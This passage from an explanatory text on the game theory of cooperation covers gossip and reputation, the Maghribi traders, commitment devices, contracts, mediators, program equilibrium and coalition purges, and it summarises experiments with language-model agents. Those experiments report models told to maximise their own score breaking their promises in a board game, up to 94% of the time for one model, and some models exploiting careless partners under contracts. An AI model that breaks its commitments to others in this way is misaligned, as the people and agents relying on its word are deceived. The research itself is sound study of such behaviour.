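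Under the leading eight, a donor who punishes a bad recipient saves *c* and keeps a good reputation, so punishing requires no sacrifice. Many other punishments do require one. Pursuing a thief takes time, and boycotting a dishonest supplier may mean paying more elsewhere. Everyone gains if thieves and cheats are deterred, but each person would rather leave the punishing to others, so punishment becomes a social dilemma of its own.

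In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that a community can deter defection even if its members know nothing about one another's records. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the community until it comes back to the person who started it. Defecting brings a larger gain in the current round, so those who pass on the punishment need not lose by it.

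Suppose four people meet in random pairs each round and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A defects on B, A gets 3, and B starts defecting too. In the next round, A and B meet again with a probability of one third and get 1 each. Otherwise each meets someone who is still cooperating and gets 3, and from then on all four defect. With these payoffs, A does better by never defecting if δ is at least about 0.69. If everyone learned of the defection at once, 0.5 would be enough. In larger groups the punishment takes longer to reach the original defector, so members have to be more patient. One accident can also destroy cooperation for the whole community, just as it does between two grim-trigger players. Kandori therefore also considered communities in which everyone carries a visible label showing whether others should punish them.

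### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of reputation among many partners is that of the Maghribis, Jewish merchants from the Muslim west who traded from Spain to Constantinople in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could save himself a voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Many of the traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat stored discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

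The economic historian Avner Greif, in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), argued that the Maghribis kept their agents honest by forming what he called a coalition. Members employed only other members as agents, and no member would employ an agent who had cheated any of them. If an agent cheated a merchant who was himself a known cheat, the other members did not count it as cheating. Simple standing makes the same exception for donors who refuse a bad recipient.

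Greif also argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would join the boycott, because an agent whom others already shun has less to lose by cheating again and so must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent can earn 5 on a voyage by cheating, or 1 per voyage in other work, and after each voyage has a 90% chance of being fit for another. An honest agent with a good name always finds work, so at a wage of *w* he can expect to earn 10*w* over his career. If he cheats, he gets 5 now and can expect to earn 9 from other work later, for a total of 14. A wage of 1.4 is therefore enough to keep him honest.

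Suppose the agent has cheated before and nobody else will hire him. If half of all jobs end after each voyage for reasons outside the agent's control, he is likely to lose his wage soon even if he behaves well. With the same figures, a merchant would have to pay him 3.2 to keep him honest. The merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, even if the merchant has no wish to avenge a colleague and does not think past cheats are less honest by nature.

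This reasoning depends on what merchants expect of one another. If each thought the others would still hire the cheat, none would have a reason to refuse him. The reasoning also assumes that a merchant loses little by replacing an agent. A merchant might keep an agent who had cheated somebody else if replacing him meant losing a valuable connection in Palermo.

Some cases in the letters seem to fit. After people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling another Maghribi's money, he complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. Around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of failing to pass on the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people had become hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it.

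Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's account. They pointed out that Maghribi traders registered partnerships in court, took debtors before Jewish and Muslim judges, and did business with Muslims, whom the supposed coalition could not discipline. They also doubted that news travelled quickly or accurately enough. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. If a boycott lasted until the accused paid compensation, a merchant could profit from a false accusation. One trader wrote that he would never have entered a partnership if he had listened to what people said, so he had evidently entered it despite bad reports.

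Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never claimed the traders avoided the courts. In the literature his critics cited, he counted only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He also argued that reputation could work without every trader hearing about every cheat, as long as merchants could make enquiries before hiring someone. About 15% of the content of the letters concerned other traders' behaviour. He found at most ten Muslim agents and partners in his critics' references, while the letters mention at least 550 Maghribi ones. He had expected traders to hire a few outsiders, but an outsider does not hope for work from other members of the group, so he has less to lose by cheating and is less attractive to hire.

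The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In a later version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. The letters show merchants reacting to how an agent had treated somebody else, but not that reputation would have been enough without courts. Yaḥyā's accuser went to court several times, then threatened to make Yaḥyā's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west" if the court did not settle the matter. The leader of the North African Jews reassured Yaḥyā that his accuser was known for making false claims, so accusers also had reputations to lose.

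### Gossip among language models

Experiments with language models let researchers switch gossip on and off, which historians cannot do. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed models to maximise their own long-term payoff in a donation game in which no pair met twice. In one condition, recipients could post a public message about how the donor had treated them, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Zhu and colleagues proved that truthful messages can support cooperation in a game with no fixed end if δ is at least *c*/*b*. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in other repeated games.

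The experiments covered eight models from 2024 and 2025, with δ = 0.99. Without gossip, six never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, five of the eight helped at least 94% of the time, and the other three between 60% and 73%. Results for those three varied widely across the five runs, and judging by the reported scores, each agent made only four decisions per run.

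When the game had a known last round, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, but their figures support this mainly for games in which cooperation is not in an agent's interest. When cooperation was in an agent's interest, the four reasoning models helped 85% of the time on average and the four chat models 87%.

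Gossip also withstood some forms of abuse. The agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer that always defected. When two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, most models still earned more than the pair did, because they compared the messages with their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and had not agreed what the numbers meant, because they needed a shared way of judging information as well as the information itself.

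In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave twenty GPT-4o mini agents a fuller reputation system. After each encounter, an agent updated its opinion of its partner and of its own reputation, decided whether to gossip, and decided whether to stay in contact. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and took part in an investment game in which one agent could keep money it had promised to share. The table gives average cooperation in the last five rounds, over five runs.

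| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept their own records of partners, so most of the improvement seems to come from direct experience and the freedom to drop bad partners rather than from indirect reciprocity. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which may be one reason it added so little there. Some agents had instructions to put the common good first, so the experiment does not show what a purely self-interested population would do.

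Reputation does not always work this well. When Tewolde and colleagues compared it with repetition, mediation and contracts, it produced the least cooperation.

### A reputation for toughness

The reputations discussed so far have been for cooperating, but a powerful party may gain more from a reputation for ruthlessness. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

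The argument about a known last round applies here too. In the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it would share the market. It would therefore share the market in every earlier town as well, and all twenty competitors enter. Selten found this conclusion hard to believe and called it a paradox.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the owner's motives can overturn the conclusion. If competitors think there is a small chance that the owner is someone who always fights, an ordinary owner has a reason to fight early on, to pass for one. In the last town, a competitor stays out only if it thinks the chance that the owner always fights is above one half. With two towns left, a chance above one quarter is enough, because an ordinary owner might fight too. Each additional town halves this threshold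 again. If the chance is 1%, competitors stay out as long as at least seven towns remain, so the chain keeps the first fourteen towns to itself without fighting anyone.

In Selten's game, a 1% doubt supports intimidation, although a similar doubt supported cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. The chain can build a reputation because it appears in every town, whereas each competitor decides only once and has no later rounds in which to benefit from having fought back. News of a price war also helps the chain, because the more widely it spreads, the fewer competitors will dare to enter.

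Publicity alone does not protect a weak party. Suppose a landlord keeps the deposit of a tenant who is leaving town and cannot afford to sue. The landlord risks losing future tenants if they hear about it, expect the same treatment and could rent elsewhere. If he owns the only flats in town, they have to rent from him anyway, and his reputation may even make them more careful to pay on time. If he cheats only foreigners, local tenants who hear about it have no selfish reason to stay away.

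Reputation protects a weak party only if the people who hear of its mistreatment have something the strong party wants and are willing to withhold it. Individual traders abroad often had too little to offer a local ruler for their displeasure to matter, which is one reason they formed merchant guilds. The people who hear of the mistreatment must also believe it is wrong to mistreat the victim. Under the leading eight norms, a person can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation and still keep a good one, even if the victim's bad reputation is undeserved. In Greif's coalition, as he defined it, members boycotted agents who had cheated a fellow member but were not required to shun those who had cheated an outsider.

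## Promises and contracts that bind

Repetition and reputation deter defection by making the defector worse off later. Parties who will never meet again, and whom nobody is watching, need something that changes their choices now. A commitment device is anything that prevents an agent from going back on a stated course of action, or makes it worse off for doing so. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up an option can benefit an agent when other people are choosing too. They respond to what they expect the agent to do, and their expectations change once the option is gone. A rational agent deciding alone has no use for a commitment device, because having fewer options cannot make it better off.

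The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems, gives it these payoffs. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it can no longer swerve. The other driver must then choose between −1 and −10, and swerves.

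This trick does not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A makes it impossible for itself to defect, B gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so B defects and A gets 0. A needs a conditional commitment to cooperate if B does and defect otherwise. This is easy to arrange if B moves first, but here neither party sees the other's choice before choosing. Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other can make one party's choice, or its payoff, depend on what the other does. An agent could also bind itself by changing its own motives, but it might then no longer be cooperating out of self-interest.

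Parties can sometimes make their commitments depend on each other by taking turns. Two states might each scrap a few warheads, check that the other has done the same, and repeat. Each gives up weapons because the other will stop if it doesn't. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a theory of such disarmament, in which players take turns to remove their own options. Each step must be small enough that the other party doesn't gain by stopping after it. Working out whether a given game has a suitable sequence of steps is computationally hard, but one always exists if the players can also rule out particular ways of randomising between their options.

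### A contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose A and B sign a contract that says a party who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other an amount *x*. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *x* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *x* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if *x* is more than 1. With a payment of 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
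|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The contract makes a defector compensate a cooperator, so each party does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cooperate, and neither pays anything. The contract also removes the risk of losing by cooperating with a defector, which remains when the parties rely on repeated interaction, so neither has to form a view about the other.

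The parties still have to agree to the contract. If it applies only when both have signed, signing is safe, because a lone signature has no effect. But a party that expects the other to refuse also gains nothing by signing. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is therefore still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

Side payments can fail to bring cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each party promises them without needing the other's consent, according to a 2005 paper by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite. Suppose that defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.5 instead of 3, and that each party promises to pay 1.6 if it defects alone. Cooperating is still the better choice whatever the other does. But A can do better by promising only 1.1. B will go on cooperating, since it gets 2 rather than 1.9 if A cooperates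 and 1.1 rather than 1 if A defects. A can then defect, pay B 1.1 and keep 2.4. B has the same reason to reduce its own promise, and if both do so they are playing a version of Chicken, in which each wants to be the one who defects. A contract that neither party can change without the other's signature prevents this.

A promise to pay is also worth little if the defector has no money or cannot be found. The parties can each leave a deposit with someone they trust, who hands it over if its owner defects alone. If they trust nobody, they can exchange hostages, as medieval rulers did when they sent relatives to live at each other's courts. A good hostage is precious to its giver but useless to its holder, who then has no motive to keep it after the giver has cooperated.

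### Mediators

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by acting for itself, because the mediator then defects for B. If B doesn't delegate, A loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for A, as A would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and it is better if the other party delegates. Unlike a contract, this arrangement requires no payments, which is useful when the parties value things they cannot transfer.

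The mediator must have the power to act. If it only recommended cooperation, either party could still get 3 instead of 2 by ignoring the recommendation while the other followed it. Both parties must also trust the mediator to follow its plan.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs may be able to cooperate without a third party. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. The idea relies on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the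 texts differ, the other program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit the matching program, even though the game is played only once.

Tennenholtz proved a more general result for games with any number of players. Each player submits the same program, which lists what everyone should do and how to punish any player who submits something different. The punishment holds the deviator to its minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can force on it. Any payoffs that the players can achieve by choosing actions, or by randomising independently, are then possible in equilibrium, as long as nobody gets less than their minimax payoff. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it needs no future rounds because the punishment happens in the same round as the deviation.

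In 2010 Adam Kalai and three colleagues proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments, whether or not they take the form of programs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes it as a theorem about correlated play, in which the parties can also coordinate their choices, for example by tossing a coin for a prize they can't divide.

These theorems allow unequal bargains as well as fair ones. If A's program defects 45% of the time and B's always cooperates, A averages 2.45 and B averages 1.1. In a repeated game, B would keep this bargain only if δ were at least about 0.91. With programs, B has to accept it even if B does not care about the future, because any other program would earn it only 1.

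However, exact matching is fragile, because an extra space or a differently named variable is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that two charitable funds run by AI might be unable to use identical code, because each would need code for its own causes. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what another program does instead of how its author wrote it.

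*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, the situation seems circular, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs do not need to have the same text.

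A simpler approach is for a program to simulate the other program and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, which he and Conitzer describe, is a program that cooperates without simulating 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about a hundred levels on average. The last level cooperates and each level above copies the one below it, so both programs cooperate.

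A player can't gain by submitting something else. Suppose a rival program cooperates with probability *y*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99*y*. Cooperating costs a player 1 and brings the other 2, so the rival gets

1 − *y* + 2(0.01 + 0.99*y*) = 1.02 + 0.98*y*.

This is highest when *y* is 1, and then it is 2. A program that always defects gets only 1.02.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless both have access to the same random numbers. Neither proofs nor simulations help if the program does not determine the agent's choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two robots that have to press a button to cooperate. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the code controls the other's hand.

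### Commitments to threats and lopsided demands

The devices that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy someone's property unless they pay, and carrying out the threat would harm him too. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer can only lose by going ahead, so a victim who understands this will not pay. But if the blackmailer has already made it impossible for himself to back down, the victim does better by paying.

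In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party that can commit first can claim most of the gain. A might publicly commit to a program that defects 45% of the time against a partner committed to always cooperating, and always defects against anyone else. B then gets 1.1 by accepting or 1 by refusing. But if B has already made the same demand of A, neither meets the other's condition, and both get 1. People may also refuse such an offer even when accepting would leave them better off. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. People typically reject very unequal splits.

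The advantage of moving first can lead to what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a commitment race. Each driver in Chicken wants to throw out the steering wheel before the other does, and if both do so at once, they crash. A country that watches a rival closely may notice it building a doomsday device in time to avoid committing to a threat of its own. But being observed can also encourage commitment, since a driver has little reason to throw out the wheel if nobody can see it happen.

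A party would reduce the danger by committing to harm the other only if it refuses a particular division of the prize, rather than demanding the whole prize. The division should be one that both expect to leave them better off than risking conflict. If both parties use the same rule to choose it, they avoid carrying out threats against each other, but the proposal can still fail if their rules differ or they disagree about what the prize is worth.

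### Who enforces the contract, and against whom

A contract needs an enforcer, and it is only as even-handed as that enforcer. Suppose A and B each agree to forfeit a deposit of 1.5 if they defect, whatever the other does. If the enforcer treats both alike, both cooperate and get 2. If the enforcer will take B's deposit but not A's, B still does better by cooperating, because defecting would gain it only 1 and lose it the deposit. A can defect without penalty, so A gets 3 and B gets 0. B would have been better off with no contract, and would not have signed if it had foreseen this. Similarly, a tenant who can't afford to sue has a lease that the landlord can enforce and the tenant cannot. Even an impartial enforcer may be unable to hold a party to the contract if that party later becomes too strong for it.

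Societies also choose which commitments to enforce. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the law does not normally let a blackmailer arrange to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. Courts in most countries also would not enforce a contract to keep prices high between the two shops described earlier. Software that enforces agreements automatically has these limits only if someone builds them in.

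### Which devices language models can use

In theory, contracts and mediators can sustain cooperation just as repetition and reputation can. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use each of these mechanisms. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play in every possible combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

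The models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before being split equally, so each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the player who paid it. The Traveler's Dilemma has the same structure as the earlier example of two AI agents who undercut each other's quality, but with prices from 2 to 5. In the trust game, an investor chooses whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it by four and chooses whether to share the proceeds.

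For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models could see the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed only what a partner had done, while the other also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, and their partners in turn. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a plan and voted on all the proposals. Each model then chose whether to play under the winning plan, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

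| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

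Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Contracts did best on average, but their lead came mainly from two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition did nearly as well, and in the trust game it did better. Contracts were far ahead in the public goods game, where a player in a repeated game cannot punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player.

Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they make the change in incentives explicit. Once a good contract is in force, a model only has to recognize that cooperating has the higher payoff. With reputation, it has to infer what its partner is like from a history and decide how to respond. Fuller histories made this harder, although in theory they should help models tell a justified defection from an unjustified one. Raising δ made little difference under repetition, and under reputation a higher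 δ went with less cooperation. Experienced human players respond to δ much more as theory predicts.

One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Of the contracts that models proposed, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when the winning plan was sound. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the better choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

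Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned the most, starting with equal numbers of each model and running for 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, the average gain fell from 7% to 2%, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. The average gain rose from 59% to 99% with repetition, and reached almost 100% with mediation and with contracts. They could not run this simulation for reputation, in which partners change every round. Cooperation rose largely because models that used the mechanisms badly became rarer, not because any model learned to use them better. Under mediation, GPT-4o would still have achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain in the final population.

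The models' stated reasons were mostly self-interested. GPT-5.2 checked their written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. Under all the mechanisms, the most common were maximising one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium. Under reputation, the models also cited uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their reasoning. This fits the theory that selfish agents can see how cooperation benefits them. But it is weak evidence about the models' motives, because their instructions told them to be selfish and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

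Contracts also let some models gain at the expense of others, so a contract can raise the total payoff while leaving a careless signatory worse off. Averaged over the four games, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. In the public goods game, Claude earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

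The ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. Tewolde notes that reputation might have done better if the models could have agreed on a norm for judging one another, and that contracts and mediation may owe some of their success to the voting procedure. The software also enforced the contracts perfectly, adjusting the payoffs at no cost and without favouring anyone.

### Contracts between unequal parties

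In most of *CoopEval*'s games, the players need each other about equally. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what happens when they don't. Two copies of the same language model, called Red and Blue, cross a small board of red and blue squares, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue chips, and each also has two green chips for the start and the goal. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player that fails gets nothing. On half of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help. The researchers told the models to pursue only their own score.

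In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to follow through. Without contracts, players broke an average of 32% of their promises when the time came to pay. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

The models could negotiate a binding contract before they moved. The first kind of contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and software carried it out. A player that could not make a payment it owed scored zero, which works like forfeiting a very large deposit. The second kind covered the same promises in ordinary language, and a separate model decided whether each move fell under the agreement. In the third kind, players promised each other a share of the points for reaching the goal.

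Contracts that software carried out raised the share of games in which both players reached the goal from 60% to 79%. Contracts in ordinary language did not help; the share with them was 57%. When each player needed the other, the models agreed to cover about the same number of squares under either kind of contract. But the models with ordinary-language contracts then traded less, often because they assumed the contract already covered what they needed.

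On the boards where only Blue needed help, the researchers counted how often both players did better than they could have without dealing with each other.

| | Players promise to pay later | Players trade chips on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 20% |
| Squares, carried out by software | 6% | 17% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 9% | 13% |
| Share of points | 10% | 26% |

Contracts made mutual gains possible where promises alone had produced none, but these gains were rare. Players who could trade on the spot had less need for commitment, and the differences are too small to show that contracts helped.

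When software carried out the players' contracts over squares, Blue, the weaker player, scored 68% higher on average on these boards than without a contract. Red's average score did not change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models playing Red failed to see how to use their advantage and settled for balanced terms. A purely self-interested Red would have had no reason to sign unless it also gained something, so Blue's improvement may have depended on Red's poor bargaining.

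Red did use its advantage when the bargaining was over points, which are easier to compare than squares. In 39% of the contracts over points on these boards, only one player was to receive anything from the other. When Red presented an offer as final, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Moving first also seems to have helped Red, which always opened the negotiations and secured around 60% of the points even on boards where the players were equally placed. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red could demand more for its help when it knew how much Blue depended on it. It negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

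## Coalitions that protect and coalitions that exclude

People who are too weak to bargain alone can sometimes join forces. Tenants who cannot afford a lawyer individually can withhold their rent together, and small states can promise to defend one another. But a group strong enough to protect its members may also be strong enough to rob outsiders, and its members may turn on each other once they have won. If the members are self-interested, a coalition protects someone only as long as the others do better with that person than without them.

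### What a group can claim

Game theorists compare coalitions by their worth, the total that the members can secure by acting together without outside help. The core is the set of divisions under which no group could make all its members better off by breaking away.

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority vote how to divide 60 coins. Any two of them can take everything, and one person alone can take nothing. For a division to be in the core, each pair must get at least 60 coins between them. Adding up these three requirements counts each person twice, so the three would need at least 90 coins in total. They have only 60, so the core is empty.

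If A, B and C start with 20 each, A and B can take 30 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 35 and keep 25. A, now left with nothing, can win C over by offering 30. The bidding can go on forever. All three have the same power, yet each is always at risk of ending up with nothing. A binding contract between A and B would stop the bidding by permanently excluding C.

Even when the core is not empty, it can be harsh. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, describe a firm that wants ten units of a good, each worth $1 to it, and two suppliers that can each produce all ten at no cost. If either supplier kept any of the $10, the firm and the other supplier could exclude it and split its share. The only division in the core therefore gives the firm $10 and the suppliers nothing.

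In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide the gains. In his method, the parties join the group one at a time, and each is credited with what it adds to the group's worth. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. In the majority game, only the second person to join adds anything, so each person's value is 20. In the other example, the firm adds $10 unless it joins first, so its value is $6.67. A supplier adds $10 only if it joins second, right after the firm, so each supplier's value is $1.67.

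The Shapley value measures how much a party contributes on average. It can be a reasonable way to split a joint bill or profit, but it does not predict what selfish bargainers will do. Two voters with 20 coins each can do better by taking 30 each. The firm and one supplier would get $8.33 between them under Shapley's division but could get $10 by dropping the other supplier, so someone would have to enforce the division against them.

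### Partners who might be next

In the majority game, a person who joins a pair at least gets a share. That share may not last if the partners cannot make binding promises. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, a 2008 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem for groups such as juntas and ruling parties. Each member has a fixed strength, and any group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else, leaving them with nothing. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their strength, so each would like fewer partners. But they cannot bind themselves to stop after one purge, and any group with more than half of the remaining strength can carry out another.

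Suppose three parties have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two together are strong enough to remove the third. But if 3 and 4 removed 5, then 4 would have more than half of the remaining strength and could remove 3. Party 3 foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three survive.

Party 3 is safe although nobody cares about it or has promised it anything. Its safety depends on the other two being unable to trust each other. If either of them died, the survivor would remove Party 3 at once.

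If a party of strength 10 joins the parties of strengths 3, 4 and 5, it has less than half of the total of 22 and cannot rule alone. The other three have 12 between them and can remove it. If the newcomer won over the parties of strengths 4 and 5, it could remove them both afterwards, because together they have only 9. Nobody can safely be its partner, so the three remove it, knowing that none of them will be next. A newcomer of strength 13 would have more than half of the total of 25 and would rule alone.

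Being weak is not always an advantage. If four agents have strengths 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest remove the weakest. This is safe for them because 4 and 7 together outweigh 10, and no two of them would remove the third, since the weaker of the two would be next. The three weakest agents together outweigh the strongest, but the two weakest would not agree to remove it because 7 would then outweigh 2 and 4 combined.

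If the parties are nearly equal in strength, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable, each size one more than double the last. A group of seven is safe because any majority of it would have four, five or six members, and a group of that size would itself split. But if one of the seven dies, three of the remaining six can have just over half the strength, and they can remove the other three without fear of a further purge.

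These results assume that everyone knows everyone else's strength and that the stronger side always wins with little damage to itself. In a real conflict, a pair might hesitate to attack a third party if they could lose, or if fighting would leave them open to attack by others. But a party that misjudges its partners' strength may join a purge and become the next victim.

### Agreements that a group can break together

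The folk theorem for repeated games covers the case where one party departs from an agreement. Ali and Liu ask which agreements survive when several parties can depart together, with each joining only if it expects to gain. They start with three people who decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each row of the table gives one person's monthly payoff.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
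|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, no arrangement is stable. When Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other. If Bella and Carol share, Carol and Ann would both prefer to share with each other, and if Carol and Ann share, Ann and Bella would.

Repetition can stop this cycle. Suppose Ann and Bella share every month, and everyone understands that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Carol will share with Ann from the next month on. By leaving, Bella would gain 1 for a month and lose 1 in every later month, so she stays if δ is at least one half. Carol would like to break the agreement but cannot do it without Bella. The punishment is believable because if Ann later left Carol for Bella, Bella and Carol would share from then on, and Ann would be alone.

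The result is stable, but it leaves Carol alone every month. If the three are patient enough, they could also take turns, so that each averages 2.

Ali and Liu prove that deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals if the parties are patient and no two of them have exactly the same interests. The parties need only name one member of each possible breakaway group as a scapegoat, who will bear the whole punishment. The scapegoat then refuses to join, so the group never forms. This can prevent a conspiracy, but it can equally prevent an alliance of people whom the existing agreement treats badly. It fails only against members whose payoffs always rise and fall together, because nobody can punish one of them without punishing the others.

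Some familiar threats don't work against groups that can change course together. Grim trigger keeps two shops cooperating by threatening permanent defection, but once the punishment begins, both would gain by agreeing to cooperate for a day, so the threat isn't believable. They need a punishment that one of them wants to continue, such as a long period in which the shop that defected accepts a worse bargain.

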